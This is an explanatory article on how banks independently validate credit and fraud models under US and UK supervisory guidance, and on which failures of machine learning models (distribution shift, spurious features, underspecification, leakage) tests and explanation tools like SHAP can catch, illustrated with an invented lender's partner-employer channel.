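# Can independent model validation in banks catch the failures of machine learning models?

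## How banks validate models, and how learned models fail

Banks use models to estimate from data, for example, the chance that a loan applicant will default or that a card payment is fraudulent, and they act on these estimates. A mistake in a model affects every decision based on it, so bank supervisors in the United States and the United Kingdom expect banks to validate their models independently. In independent validation, people who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval review it before the bank relies on it and continue to review it afterwards.

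Validation practices developed around models whose form the designers chose. For a traditional credit scorecard, analysts pick a dozen or so inputs, decide how each can affect the score, and use past data only to set the weights. For a learned model, machine learning software fits the whole relation between inputs and output from data, often across hundreds of inputs. Learned models often predict better than scorecards, but they can also fail for reasons their builders never considered. It is an open question how many of those failures validators' checks can catch, and how soon.

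### What counts as a model

A credit scoring model estimates a borrower's probability of default (PD), the chance that the borrower defaults within a set period, usually one year. The bank uses it to decide whom to lend to, at what rate, and how much to set aside for losses. A fraud model scores card payments as they arrive, and the bank blocks or holds the ones that score highest. Money-laundering models search accounts for suspicious patterns and send alerts to investigators. In trading, a value-at-risk model estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred.

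The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011, and it shaped American practice for fifteen years. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A model has input, processing and reporting parts, and validators should examine all three, because a correct calculation on bad data does as much harm as a bad calculation.

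The American agencies narrowed the definition of a model in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) counts only "complex" methods as models, which excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. By contrast, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, allows a model's output to be qualitative. The authority explained in *PS6/23* (2023), its reply to industry comments, that it wanted the definition to include machine learning systems that recommend products to customers.

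The boundary between models and other systems matters most for systems that detect money laundering. A fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above some threshold is probably not a model under the American definition, but a learned model that scores the same deposits is. The Prudential Regulation Authority said banks should consider applying parts of the model framework to complex rule-based systems even if they are not models, and gave money-laundering detection as an example.

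Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and OCC traced it to errors in a model's theory, data or code, and to the use of sound models where they do not fit. A bank may deliberately apply a model to a new market, or it may keep using one without noticing that customers' behavior has changed. Unnoticed misuse is a particular danger with learned models, because they keep applying the patterns in their training data, whatever caused those patterns.

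### Who builds, validates and audits

In a large bank, a credit model's developers are the data scientists who design and test it. The model owner, usually someone in the lending business, is accountable for how the model performs and how the bank uses it. Users base decisions on the model's output. The validation function is the unit that independently validates the model. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's scheme, validators give an opinion on whether the model suits its purpose and recommend for or against approval, and another person or committee decides.

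Internal audit reviews the validation process but does not validate the models a second time. Auditors check whether the bank's list of models is complete, whether validations happen on time, and whether validators have the skills and incentives to report problems. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised in 2011 that auditors who have done some of the validation should not assess the framework as a whole.

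Developers run many of the tests used in validation because they know the model best. The 2011 guidance accepted this as long as an independent party critically reviewed their work and ran additional tests. The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise lets owners, users or developers monitor a model in use, while validators judge whether the monitoring is adequate. An independent validation can therefore rely on a good deal of evidence from the developers.

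Effective challenge is supposed to keep validation honest. It means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC said it requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on a model's launch lacks the incentive to challenge it, and one who has never worked with machine learning may lack the competence. Influence is the hardest to see from outside, and the agencies proposed looking for cases where a bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of what validators found.

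Their case for independence rests partly on how users behave. People in the business do question models, but mostly when the results hurt them. When an estimate works in their favor, they are less likely to object, and they may conclude that model risk is low simply because the results look good. For example, a lending team has little reason to complain about a model that approves too many loans until the losses appear.

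Supervisors differ on how much organizational separation independence requires. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects validators to have reporting lines separate from those of developers and owners. In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and other US agencies explicitly emphasize the rigor of the review rather than organizational structure. Neither position establishes how independent validators are in practice.

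### The three components of validation

American guidance has divided validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring since 2011, and the 2026 revision kept the division.

To assess conceptual soundness, validators check whether a model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. They read the documentation, ask why the developers chose each variable, and check whether the borrowers in the training data resemble the bank's future borrowers. They also run sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the output moves by a plausible amount. A large jump suggests that the model is unstable. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected such modeling choices to agree with published research and sound industry practice.

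Much of that review can't be applied to a learned model, because it contains no theory of default for a validator to compare with the research. In 2026 the Federal Reserve acknowledged that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to an output, or to compare the model with other models. Practitioners have moved much of the review to the inputs. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024), which draws on more than a decade of work under the 2011 guidance, recommends that business experts judge which variables are relevant. It also favors inputs whose effect runs in one direction, because a person can check that direction without understanding the whole model. For example, higher income generally goes with a better credit score.

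Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what then happened. Its best-known form is backtesting, in which validators compare forecasts with actual results for a period that the developers did not use. The comparison has to match the forecast's horizon, so testing a one-year probability of default requires a year of outcomes. For value-at-risk, validators count the days on which losses exceeded the model's figure and check whether those days cluster. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned against relying on any single test, because some tests show whether a model ranks cases correctly and others show whether its numbers are accurate.

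Once a model is in use, ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, clients or markets have made it unfit for its purpose. One source of evidence is overrides, the cases in which staff set aside the model's output. If loan officers often overrule a model and turn out to be right, the model probably needs revision.

The 2011 American guidance also included process verification in monitoring, which means checking that the data feeds are accurate and that the code in production does what the approved model does. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats this as a separate part of validation. The American agencies left it out of the validation section when they rewrote their guidance, perhaps because they regard it as ordinary software control. They also dropped the expectation that a bank review every model at least once a year, and the timing now depends on the nature of the model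 and its use.

Validators normally finish their work before a bank first uses a model. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until they are fixed, except under very tight constraints. The 2026 guidance is less strict about timing, since an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, provided the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely.

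### The rules and their force

Bankers know the 2011 guidance as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's label for it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is considerably shorter. The OCC withdrew several other texts the same day, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

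The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also apply to smaller banks with many complex models. It covers learned models such as those that score loans and payments, but not generative or agentic AI. The OCC (2026) confirmed this distinction in a November framework for its examiners.

SR 26-2 is not enforceable on its own. The FDIC's notice to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. A footnote in the guidance still allows supervisors to act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. To criticize a bank for never backtesting its default model, an examiner therefore has to connect the omission to a violation of law or to an unsafe or unsound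 practice.

The UK principles, SS1/23, took effect on May 17, 2024. They apply to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. The Prudential Regulation Authority had first proposed to cover all firms. Like the American agencies, it sets out expectations, but its expectations are stricter. Each firm should make a named senior manager responsible for the framework, assess itself against the principles at least once a year, and be able to hand over the results on request. The American agencies ask for nothing comparable.

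The UK authority also asked whether its principles were enough for machine learning. The eleven respondents who answered broadly agreed that they were, but noted that such models can be hard to explain and that some recalibrate themselves frequently. This is rather weak evidence, since firms have an interest in avoiding more rules.

### A lender opens a channel

As a hypothetical example, a lender uses a machine learning model to predict loan defaults. One input records whether the applicant came through a partner employer, a company that offers the lender's loans to its staff. In the training data, 30% of borrowers came this way, and only 2% of them defaulted, compared with 6% of other borrowers and 4.8% overall. Their default rate was lower because employers vetted applicants before referring them, but the training data don't record the vetting.

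The lender then opens the channel to everyone. Vetting stops, and borrowers who arrive through the channel now default at 6%, like the rest. The model is unchanged, so it still predicts low risk for them. If it assigns them the old default rate of 2%, the lender expects 20 defaults per 1,000 borrowers but gets 60.

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC gave a warning that closely fits this lender. If credit models do not promptly account for changes in underwriting, a bank could make costly decisions before any deterioration in the models' performance becomes apparent.

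### How learned models fail

Two measures of quality are common in credit modeling. One is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Take the lender's channel input alone as an example. Of every 1,000 borrowers in the training data, 48 defaulted and 952 repaid. Partner employers brought in 6 of the defaulters and 294 of those who repaid. For a random pair of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, the channel ranks them correctly 27% of the time and wrongly 9% of the time. In the remaining 64% of pairs, both borrowers have the same channel value, so they tie. Ties count half, which gives an AUC of about 0.59, so the input helps, but a usable model needs other inputs too.

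A model is well calibrated if its PDs match actual default rates, so that about 2% of borrowers given a PD of 2% go on to default. Calibration is largely independent of how well the model ranks borrowers, which the AUC measures. Doubling every PD, for example, would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Ranking matters more to a bank that accepts the safest 1,000 applicants, while calibration matters more to one that sets interest rates or loss reserves from the PD.

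Most of the other failures concern what happens when the world in use differs from the training data. The general name for any such difference is distribution shift. Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome. The probability of seeing a given borrower with a given outcome then splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is the mix of borrowers, and p(y | x) is the risk that a borrower with given inputs carries. Covariate shift is a change in the mix while the risk for given inputs stays the same. For example, a lender that advertises at universities will see more young applicants with short credit histories, but such applicants will be as risky as before. The model may still predict their risk well, or it may do badly because its training data included few of them. Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so applicants with the same inputs now carry a different risk.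 At the invented lender, the risk for those who "applied through a partner employer" rose from 2% to 6%. If the open channel also draws in more people, covariate shift occurs too.

The distinction between covariate shift and a changed relation depends on which inputs the model has. If the lender had recorded vetting as an input, the same event would count as covariate shift, because vetted borrowers would still default at 2% and unvetted ones at 6%, and only the mix would have changed. Much of what banks see as a changed relation may be a change in something they never recorded.

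The channel is also a spurious feature, an input that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that may not hold in use. Partner-employer borrowers did default less, and a model that ignored this would have predicted worse at the time. But their default rate was low because of the vetting, and the model learned to predict it from the channel.

Underspecification means that many models score equally well on test data but behave differently in use. In the earlier example where the lender records vetting, if every partner-employer applicant in the training data was vetted and nobody else was, a model that relies on the channel and a model that relies on vetting would make identical predictions for every past borrower. Once the channel opens, the first model gives new arrivals 2%, while the second gives them the correct 6%. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one the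 bank ends up with can depend on chance, such as the random starting point of the training software. A bank whose model has hundreds of overlapping inputs probably has many such ties without knowing it.

Data leakage occurs when developers assemble training or test data containing information that the model will not have when it makes real decisions. The model then appears to perform better in development than it does in use. For example, the number of times the collections department has contacted a borrower predicts default very well, because the department calls people who have already stopped paying, but that number is always zero for a new applicant. A less obvious form of leakage occurs when records of the same borrower appear in both the training data and the test data, so the model can score well partly by memorizing borrowers.

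Finally, an implementation error occurs when the approved model is sound but the system that runs it does something else. This can happen with any model, learned or not. A data feed might deliver monthly income where the model expects annual income, or a programmer might code missing values as zero. The Federal Reserve and OCC described spreadsheets and other tools that users build as especially prone to such errors. The risk is somewhat greater for learned models, since a model with hundreds of inputs depends on hundreds of feeds, and one wrong feed may shift the scores by too little for anyone to notice. Further tests on the developers' copy of the model will not reveal the error, because that copy is correct.

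## Testing before use: held-out data, later data and stress tests

A bank can test a new model only on past borrowers, because only they have repaid or defaulted. Validators can choose which past borrowers to use, and they can alter the records to imitate conditions that have not occurred. The failures a test can reveal depend on those choices.

### Random held-out data

In the most common test, developers set aside a random sample of borrowers, say a fifth, before they train the model. They fit the model to the rest, apply it to the sample, and compare its predictions with what those borrowers did. They usually report an AUC and some measure of calibration. This test is good at detecting overfitting, where a model memorizes quirks of individual borrowers in the training data. An overfitted model does much worse on the held-out sample than on the data it learned from.

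D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe passing a test on held-out data as a guarantee about average performance only on future data from the same distribution as the training data. The held-out borrowers are chosen at random from the same data as the training borrowers, so any accident that shaped the training data also shaped the held-out sample.

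Suppose the invented lender trains its model on loans made in 2022 and 2023 and holds out 10,000 borrowers, about 3,000 of whom came through partner employers. The model predicts a PD of 2% for this group, or about 60 defaults. About 60 of them do default, because employers vetted these borrowers just as they vetted those in the training data, so the model passes. Holding out a million borrowers would measure the model's performance under vetting more precisely, but it still wouldn't show how the model performs without vetting.

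Testing on randomly held-out data also fails to detect many forms of data leakage. For example, the number of contacts from the collections department also appears in the held-out borrowers' records, so it improves the test score. Developers can more easily prevent leakage through repeated records of one borrower by keeping all of that borrower's records on the same side of the split.

How a bank should split its data for training and testing depends on how it will use the model. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns), illustrates this with two fraud analysts. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can test on a random sample, because the cases she will judge come from the same pool. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions. He has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split here would overstate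 the performance of models that exploit information from the future.

Lenders need to predict how future applicants will repay, but much of the published evidence on credit models comes from tests that ignore time. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults using cross-validation, which repeats the held-out test until every borrower has been in the test sample. The newest tabular foundation models had the best average results. These models learn from huge collections of mostly synthetic tables and then make predictions for a new table without further training. A developer could reasonably cite this ranking when choosing a method, but it is weak evidence of how well the method will predict defaults among next year's applicants.

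### Later data

An out-of-time test uses test data from a later period than the training data. Validators calculate the same measures as in the random test and check how far they have fallen. A large fall suggests that borrowers, or the relation between inputs and default, changed between the two periods.

The lender's model passes this test too. Its validators use loans made in 2024, whose last outcomes arrive at the end of 2025. Employers vetted every borrower who came through the partner-employer channel in 2024, so about 2% of them defaulted, as predicted. The model goes live in January 2026, and the lender opens the channel to everyone in June. The test would have shown the problem only if the 2024 loans had included unvetted borrowers from the channel. For a one-year PD, even the newest loans in a complete out-of-time test are about a year old when the model makes its first decision.

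A test on the 2024 records can also miss the collections leak. If developers draw those records from the same database, the contact count is already filled in for borrowers who later stopped paying. Validators have to rebuild each record as it stood on the day of the application to expose the leak.

The drop in models' performance on later data varies greatly. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) used a public set of 590,540 transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. It compared a test on randomly selected transactions with one in which the models trained on the earliest 75% of transactions and predicted the latest 25%. The models included an LSTM, which is a neural network designed for sequences, and XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

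| Model | AUC, random test | AUC, later data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.9205 | 0.8579 | −0.0626 |
| XGBoost | 0.9021 | 0.9004 | −0.0017 |
| Weighted average of both | 0.9289 | 0.8898 | −0.0391 |

A validator who used only the random test would have ranked XGBoost last of the three models, but it performed best on later data. The LSTM's drop in performance may not be typical, because it comes from one dataset in a thinly documented, single-author paper. Uddin attributes the drop to changing fraud tactics but does not test that explanation. Another possibility is that the random split put transactions from the same card in both the training and test data, and the LSTM did better on the random test because it could recognize cards from training.

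Other evidence suggests the opposite about which models are stable. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, assembled eight industrial datasets, including one on loan defaults with 696 inputs, and compared random splits with time-based splits of the same size. XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks was smaller on later data in six of the eight datasets, but not in the loan data. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that XGBoost had exploited time-based leakage in the random tests. Neither type of model seems reliably safer, so validators have to run the out-of-time test on the specific model they are validating.

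*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) studied about 1.35 million loans made between 2007 and 2018. An XGBoost model trained on loans from before 2010 and never updated had an average AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years. A model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans averaged 0.661. Correcting the old model's probabilities each year reduced its calibration error but left its AUC at 0.608, because the correction does not change how the model ranks the loans.

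The difference of 0.053 probably overstates the benefit of retraining. Each yearly model learned from loans made up to the previous December, but a lender would not yet know the outcomes of many of those loans. The study also has no test on randomly held-out loans for comparison, so it does not show how far the first model fell short of what its validators would have expected.

A model can also rank borrowers as well as before while its probabilities become less accurate. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), three credit models had slightly higher AUCs on later data than on the ordinary test, but their Brier scores were worse by 0.047 to 0.049. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), so lower is better. Part of the rise occurred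 because defaults became more common, which tends to increase the score by itself. Still, a validator who checked only the AUC would have passed all three models without noticing that their probabilities needed attention. By contrast, *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) reports a somewhat lower AUC on later data for each of its three models, with the models still in the same order.

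### Changed borrowers or a changed relation

When a model does worse on later data, validators want to know whether the mix of borrowers changed (covariate shift) or the risk that goes with given inputs (concept shift). *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a way to split the loss. Let R_P(x) be the model's average error on borrowers with inputs x in the training period, and R_Q(x) the same for the later period. Write E_P and E_Q for averages over the borrowers of each period, and E_S for an average over a mix of borrowers that occurs in both. Then:

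E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

Only the mix of borrowers changes in the first and last brackets, and only the relation changes in the middle one. If the lender opens its channel and the mix of applicants stays the same, the first and last brackets are zero and the whole loss is in the middle one.

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, turned a similar idea into a procedure for credit validators to explain a fall in the KS statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of defaulters and non-defaulters, and many lenders use it alongside the AUC. Validators first check whether the fall could be due to chance. They then adjust the old sample to match the new mix of products and channels, and then the new mix of inputs. They treat any fall that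 these steps don't explain as possible deterioration of the model. A brand-new channel has no earlier benchmark, so Wang recommends monitoring it separately.

It is still unclear which kind of shift causes most of the performance loss in credit models. Wang tested the procedure only on simulated data. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applied the 2023 decomposition to various kinds of tabular data, but not to loans over time. The answer also depends on which inputs the bank records.

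### Performance by segment

A model can be accurate on average because its errors cancel. To find such errors, validators divide the test data by region, loan type, credit score or some other characteristic and measure the model's performance on each part. Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest using software to group similar borrowers, which can reveal poor performance in groups nobody thought to define, such as people with short credit histories and low scores.

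Suppose the lender had a second model that did not use the channel and gave every borrower a PD of 4.8%. Its average would be exactly right, but it would predict too many defaults among partner-employer borrowers and too few among the rest. The model that uses the channel would be right for both groups. So before the channel opens, the model that will later fail does better on the segment test.

A model's accuracy is hard to judge in small segments. If the model predicts a PD of 2% for each of 100 borrowers, a validator expects two defaults, and even five would be only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

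### Perturbed inputs

Validators can also run tests based on sensitivity analysis, which do not require them to know who defaulted. In the noise tests that Sudjianto and Zhang describe, validators change inputs slightly at random, and a large change in the output suggests that the model has fitted noise. In an invariance test, validators change something that should not matter, such as the formatting of an application, and check that the PD stays the same.

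A more targeted test compares records that are identical except for one input. If the lender's validators change only the channel on an application, from partner employer to direct, the PD rises from 2% to 6%. This shows that the model relies heavily on the channel. But the historical default rates of the two groups differ by the same amount, so the jump looks justified unless someone asks why partner-employer borrowers default less. Explanation tools estimate each input's contribution, but validators would still have to ask why those borrowers default less.

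Perturbation works much better against the collections leak. When validators set the contact count to zero for all test borrowers, as it would be for new applicants, the model loses the information it relied on and its AUC drops. Validators can also divide every income by twelve to measure the damage if a faulty data feed put monthly figures in an annual field. Finding out whether the live feed has this fault requires checks on the production system.

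### Simulated shifts

The most ambitious tests simulate a whole population that the bank has not yet seen. The easiest method is to reweight past borrowers. For example, the lender's validators might test what would happen if the partner channel grew from 30% to 60% of loans by giving more weight to each partner-employer borrower and less to each direct borrower. The model then predicts 36 defaults per 1,000 borrowers, and the reweighted data also show 36, so the model passes. But if the channel grew to that size because the lender opened it to everyone, 60 borrowers per 1,000 would default. The test misses this because reweighting changes the share of borrowers who come through the channel but still uses the outcomes of the channel's past borrowers, who were vetted.

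Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the error this assumption can cause. Their model predicted which users of a music streaming service would cancel. In one simulation, the population contained more users with little activity. In another, a failed join between database tables recorded active users as inactive. Recorded activity fell in both. They reweighted old data to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations the model finds with the share of its predicted cancellations that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when the population had changed, but by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed would have given a smaller error of 0.09.

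To test what would happen if partner employers stopped vetting applicants, the lender's validators would have to change the relation between inputs and outcome themselves. They could take past direct borrowers and relabel them as partner-employer borrowers, keeping their actual outcomes. The model would give these borrowers a PD of 2%, but their actual default rate would be 6%, so the test would expose the failure before launch. The test is easy to run, but someone has to know that employers vet applicants and think of the possibility that they might stop. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that old data may offer little insight into the new situation when the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Sudjianto and Zhang recommend simulating recessions, but this has the same difficulty. Validators can raise unemployment in the inputs, but they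 have to assume how many more borrowers would default.

Researchers avoid some of these assumptions by holding out a real group that differs from the rest. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced a collection of such tests when little research had examined shift in tabular data. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, used three of its datasets to test nine tabular foundation models. AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. The fall was largest for predicting lead in children's blood when the held-out group differed in household poverty, and moderate for home-equity credit. Newer types of model evidently still lose accuracy under shift. A bank can use the same design by leaving one region or sales channel out of the training data and testing the model on it,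 although this shows only how the model performs under differences that already exist.

### Equal scores, different behavior

So far each test has concerned a single trained model. D'Amour and colleagues instead trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same images with the same method, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the software's random choices. The copies performed almost identically on the ordinary test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

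They then tested the copies on heavily pixelated versions of the test images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation across copies rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. How well a copy handled pixelated images depended on its seed, which is an example of underspecification.

Two of the researchers' other experiments used data that resemble bank data more than photographs do. In the first, 15 neural networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records and had similar test scores. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed laboratory tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The networks performed worse and their scores varied more, because they relied to different degrees on when and how staff order tests. The lender's channel is a similar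 input, since it reflects how an organization works as well as the person it describes. The second experiment used 1,000 simple linear models that predicted eye pressure from overlapping genetic inputs. They performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on others, so underspecification can affect simple scorecards too.

A validator's obvious response is to train several copies with different seeds and run the same stress tests on each. If the results vary widely, the data were not enough to settle something important about the model. This would work at a lender that recorded both vetting and channel, because copies that relied on different inputs would give different predictions for an unvetted applicant from a partner employer. The invented lender never recorded vetting, so the channel is the best predictor available, and the test would miss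 the problem because every copy relies on the channel and gives similar results. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from underspecification, since identically trained models would be expected to share it.

Later studies found similar patterns in tabular data. Rubachev and colleagues trained each model with 15 seeds and found that scores generally varied more on later data than on random test data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), which builds on their benchmark, reports that results are severely unstable when developers use a random split during training, and depend on the split and the seed. In the home-equity data, Loza and colleagues found AUCs between 0.70 and 0.74 on the ordinary test and wider differences on the shifted data. However, they compared different models rather than copies of one, and the ordinary test had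 only 278 cases, so chance could move each AUC by about 0.03.

More data of the same kind would not show which copy to trust. D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging the copies may not help either, because some of them behave badly under the new conditions. They suggest adding requirements that rule out unwanted behavior. In a preliminary experiment on the hospital records, a model trained without the time of day did as well on the ordinary test as one trained with it. Likewise, a lender that recorded vetting could drop the channel from its model without doing worse on past data.

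### What a validator can conclude from a pass

Passing a test is evidence only about the trained model that was tested, under the conditions of that test. If the bank retrains the model, even on the same data, the new version may behave differently under stress, so the bank cannot rely on the old stress results. This matters for models that frequently recalibrate themselves. A pass also covers only what the validators measured, whether ranking, calibration or both.

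For the invented lender, the validation staff could accurately conclude that the PDs held for loans made through 2024, when employers were vetting everyone who came through the channel. They could recommend approval on the condition that this vetting continues, and require a new review if it changes. To write that condition, they would have to learn about the vetting from the people who run the channel, because the test data do not record it.

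## Finding spurious features: human review and explanation tools

Validators can ask about the channel when they review the model's inputs, which is a routine part of assessing conceptual soundness. They list the inputs, rank them by how strongly each affects the predictions, and ask someone who knows the business whether each effect makes sense. For a learned model, they use software to estimate the effects.

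This review can fail because the software misreports what the model relies on, or because the reviewers accept an input they should have questioned. At the invented lender, the software correctly ranks the partner-employer channel first. The head of lending finds that reasonable because people who come through an employer have steady jobs, and nobody mentions vetting.

### How the tools measure influence

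One of the most widely used tools is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It applies a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the amount to divide is the difference between one applicant's PD and the average PD. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, give the share of input j, known as its Shapley value, as:

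φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ p(S ∪ {j}) − p(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty set. The term p(S) is the average prediction when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do across borrowers, so the last bracket is the effect of adding j to S. The fraction in front is the chance that exactly the inputs in S come before j when the inputs are added one at a time in random order.

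Suppose the lender's model has only two inputs, the channel and whether the applicant has ever missed a payment, and gives these PDs:

| Channel | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 10% |
| Partner employer | 1.75% | 3% |

One borrower in five has missed a payment, whichever channel they used, so the averages are still 6% for direct borrowers, 2% for partner-employer borrowers and 4.8% overall. Take a partner-employer applicant who has missed a payment and has a PD of 3%. Adding the channel first moves the average from 4.8% to 2%. Adding the missed payment first moves it from 4.8% to 7.9%, and adding the channel then brings it down to 3%. Both orders have a weight of one half, so in percentage points:

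φ_channel = ½(2 − 4.8) + ½(3 − 7.9) = −3.85

φ_missed = ½(7.9 − 4.8) + ½(3 − 2) = +2.05

The two values add up to −1.8, the difference between this applicant's 3% and the average of 4.8%. To rank the inputs for the whole model, validators average the absolute values over all borrowers. The channel averages 1.68 points and missed payments average 1.24, so the channel ranks first.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 40 inputs, there are about 550 billion sets S for each input, so the software uses a sample, and a different sample can give a somewhat different explanation. SHAP also usually varies the remaining inputs independently. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that one common version can change an applicant's debt without changing the ratio of debt to income. Some of its averages therefore include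 predictions for impossible combinations of inputs.

Overlapping inputs cause another difficulty, because the importance score is split between them. Suppose the lender also records whether the employer deducts repayments from pay, and that this is true of all partner-employer borrowers and nobody else. A model that relied equally on this input and the channel would make the same predictions as before for every past borrower. But each of the two would score only 0.84, and missed payments would move to the top of the ranking. With a dozen overlapping inputs, the channel might rank so low that reviewers never reach it. Blattner and Spiess advise grouping closely correlated inputs for this reason.

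García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) applied SHAP to a real credit database and found that an applicant's explanation can change when the rest of the portfolio changes, even if the applicant does not. In the lender's case, if the partner channel grew from 30% to 60% of borrowers, the same applicant would still have a PD of 3%, but the channel's contribution would shrink from −3.85 to −2.2 points. The study also found that two versions of SHAP gave very similar results even with correlated inputs. That is somewhat reassuring, although both versions could still be misleading.

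LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes small changes to one applicant's inputs, records the model's predictions, and fits a simple linear model to them. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input changes for all borrowers. For the lender's channel, the plot would show the same jump from 2% to 6% as the perturbation test. Permutation importance shuffles one input among the borrowers and measures how far the AUC falls. It shows how much the model relies on the input, but not whether the input raises or lowers the PD.

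### Models that people can read directly

Developers can avoid these approximations by building a model whose workings people can read. The best-known type is the generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input. Some versions also let pairs of inputs interact:

f(x) = g_0 + Σ_j g_j(x_j) + Σ_{j<l} g_jl(x_j, x_l)

The constant g_0 is the overall average, each g_j is the effect of one input, and each g_jl is the joint effect of two. Machine learning software fits these functions to data, so they can take almost any shape, but a reviewer can plot every one. Sudjianto and Zhang also consider some neural networks readable, because these networks divide borrowers into regions and apply an ordinary linear formula within each. A reviewer can look up the exact formula for any applicant, though a large network may have very many regions.

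A GAM's curves are the model itself, so reviewers don't have to wonder whether an estimate of influence is accurate, but they still have to judge each curve. The lender's channel variable has only two values, so its "curve" is two points, with partner-employer applicants well below direct ones. The head of lending would see the same effect that SHAP showed and would probably find it just as reasonable.

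### Whether the tools find the right inputs

Testing an explanation tool is hard because nobody knows the true drivers of default in real loan data. Alonso and Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain, so generated 250 artificial loan datasets with 45 to 100 inputs each. They set how informative each input was by controlling how much its values differed between defaulters and other borrowers, and by adding noise, scrambled entries and missing values. They trained an XGBoost model and a neural network on every dataset and compared how the tools ranked the inputs by importance with the true ranking. SHAP came closer to the true ranking than permutation importance did, particularly for XGBoost, but its accuracy varied considerably with the dataset and the model.

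*Should we trust the credit decisions provided by machine learning models?* (2022), a short brief by the same economists, includes a worked example with 40 inputs. The XGBoost model predicted very well, with an AUC of 0.95. SHAP ranked the most informative input first, but it ranked the second most informative input third and the third most informative eighth. A reviewer who looked only at the top five would have missed one of the three main drivers of default.

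SHAP may not have caused the error, however. The true ranking describes how important each input is in the data, but a model can predict well with a different order of importance. SHAP might then describe the model correctly and still disagree with the true ranking. The 250 datasets were easier for the tools than real ones would be, because their inputs were almost uncorrelated.

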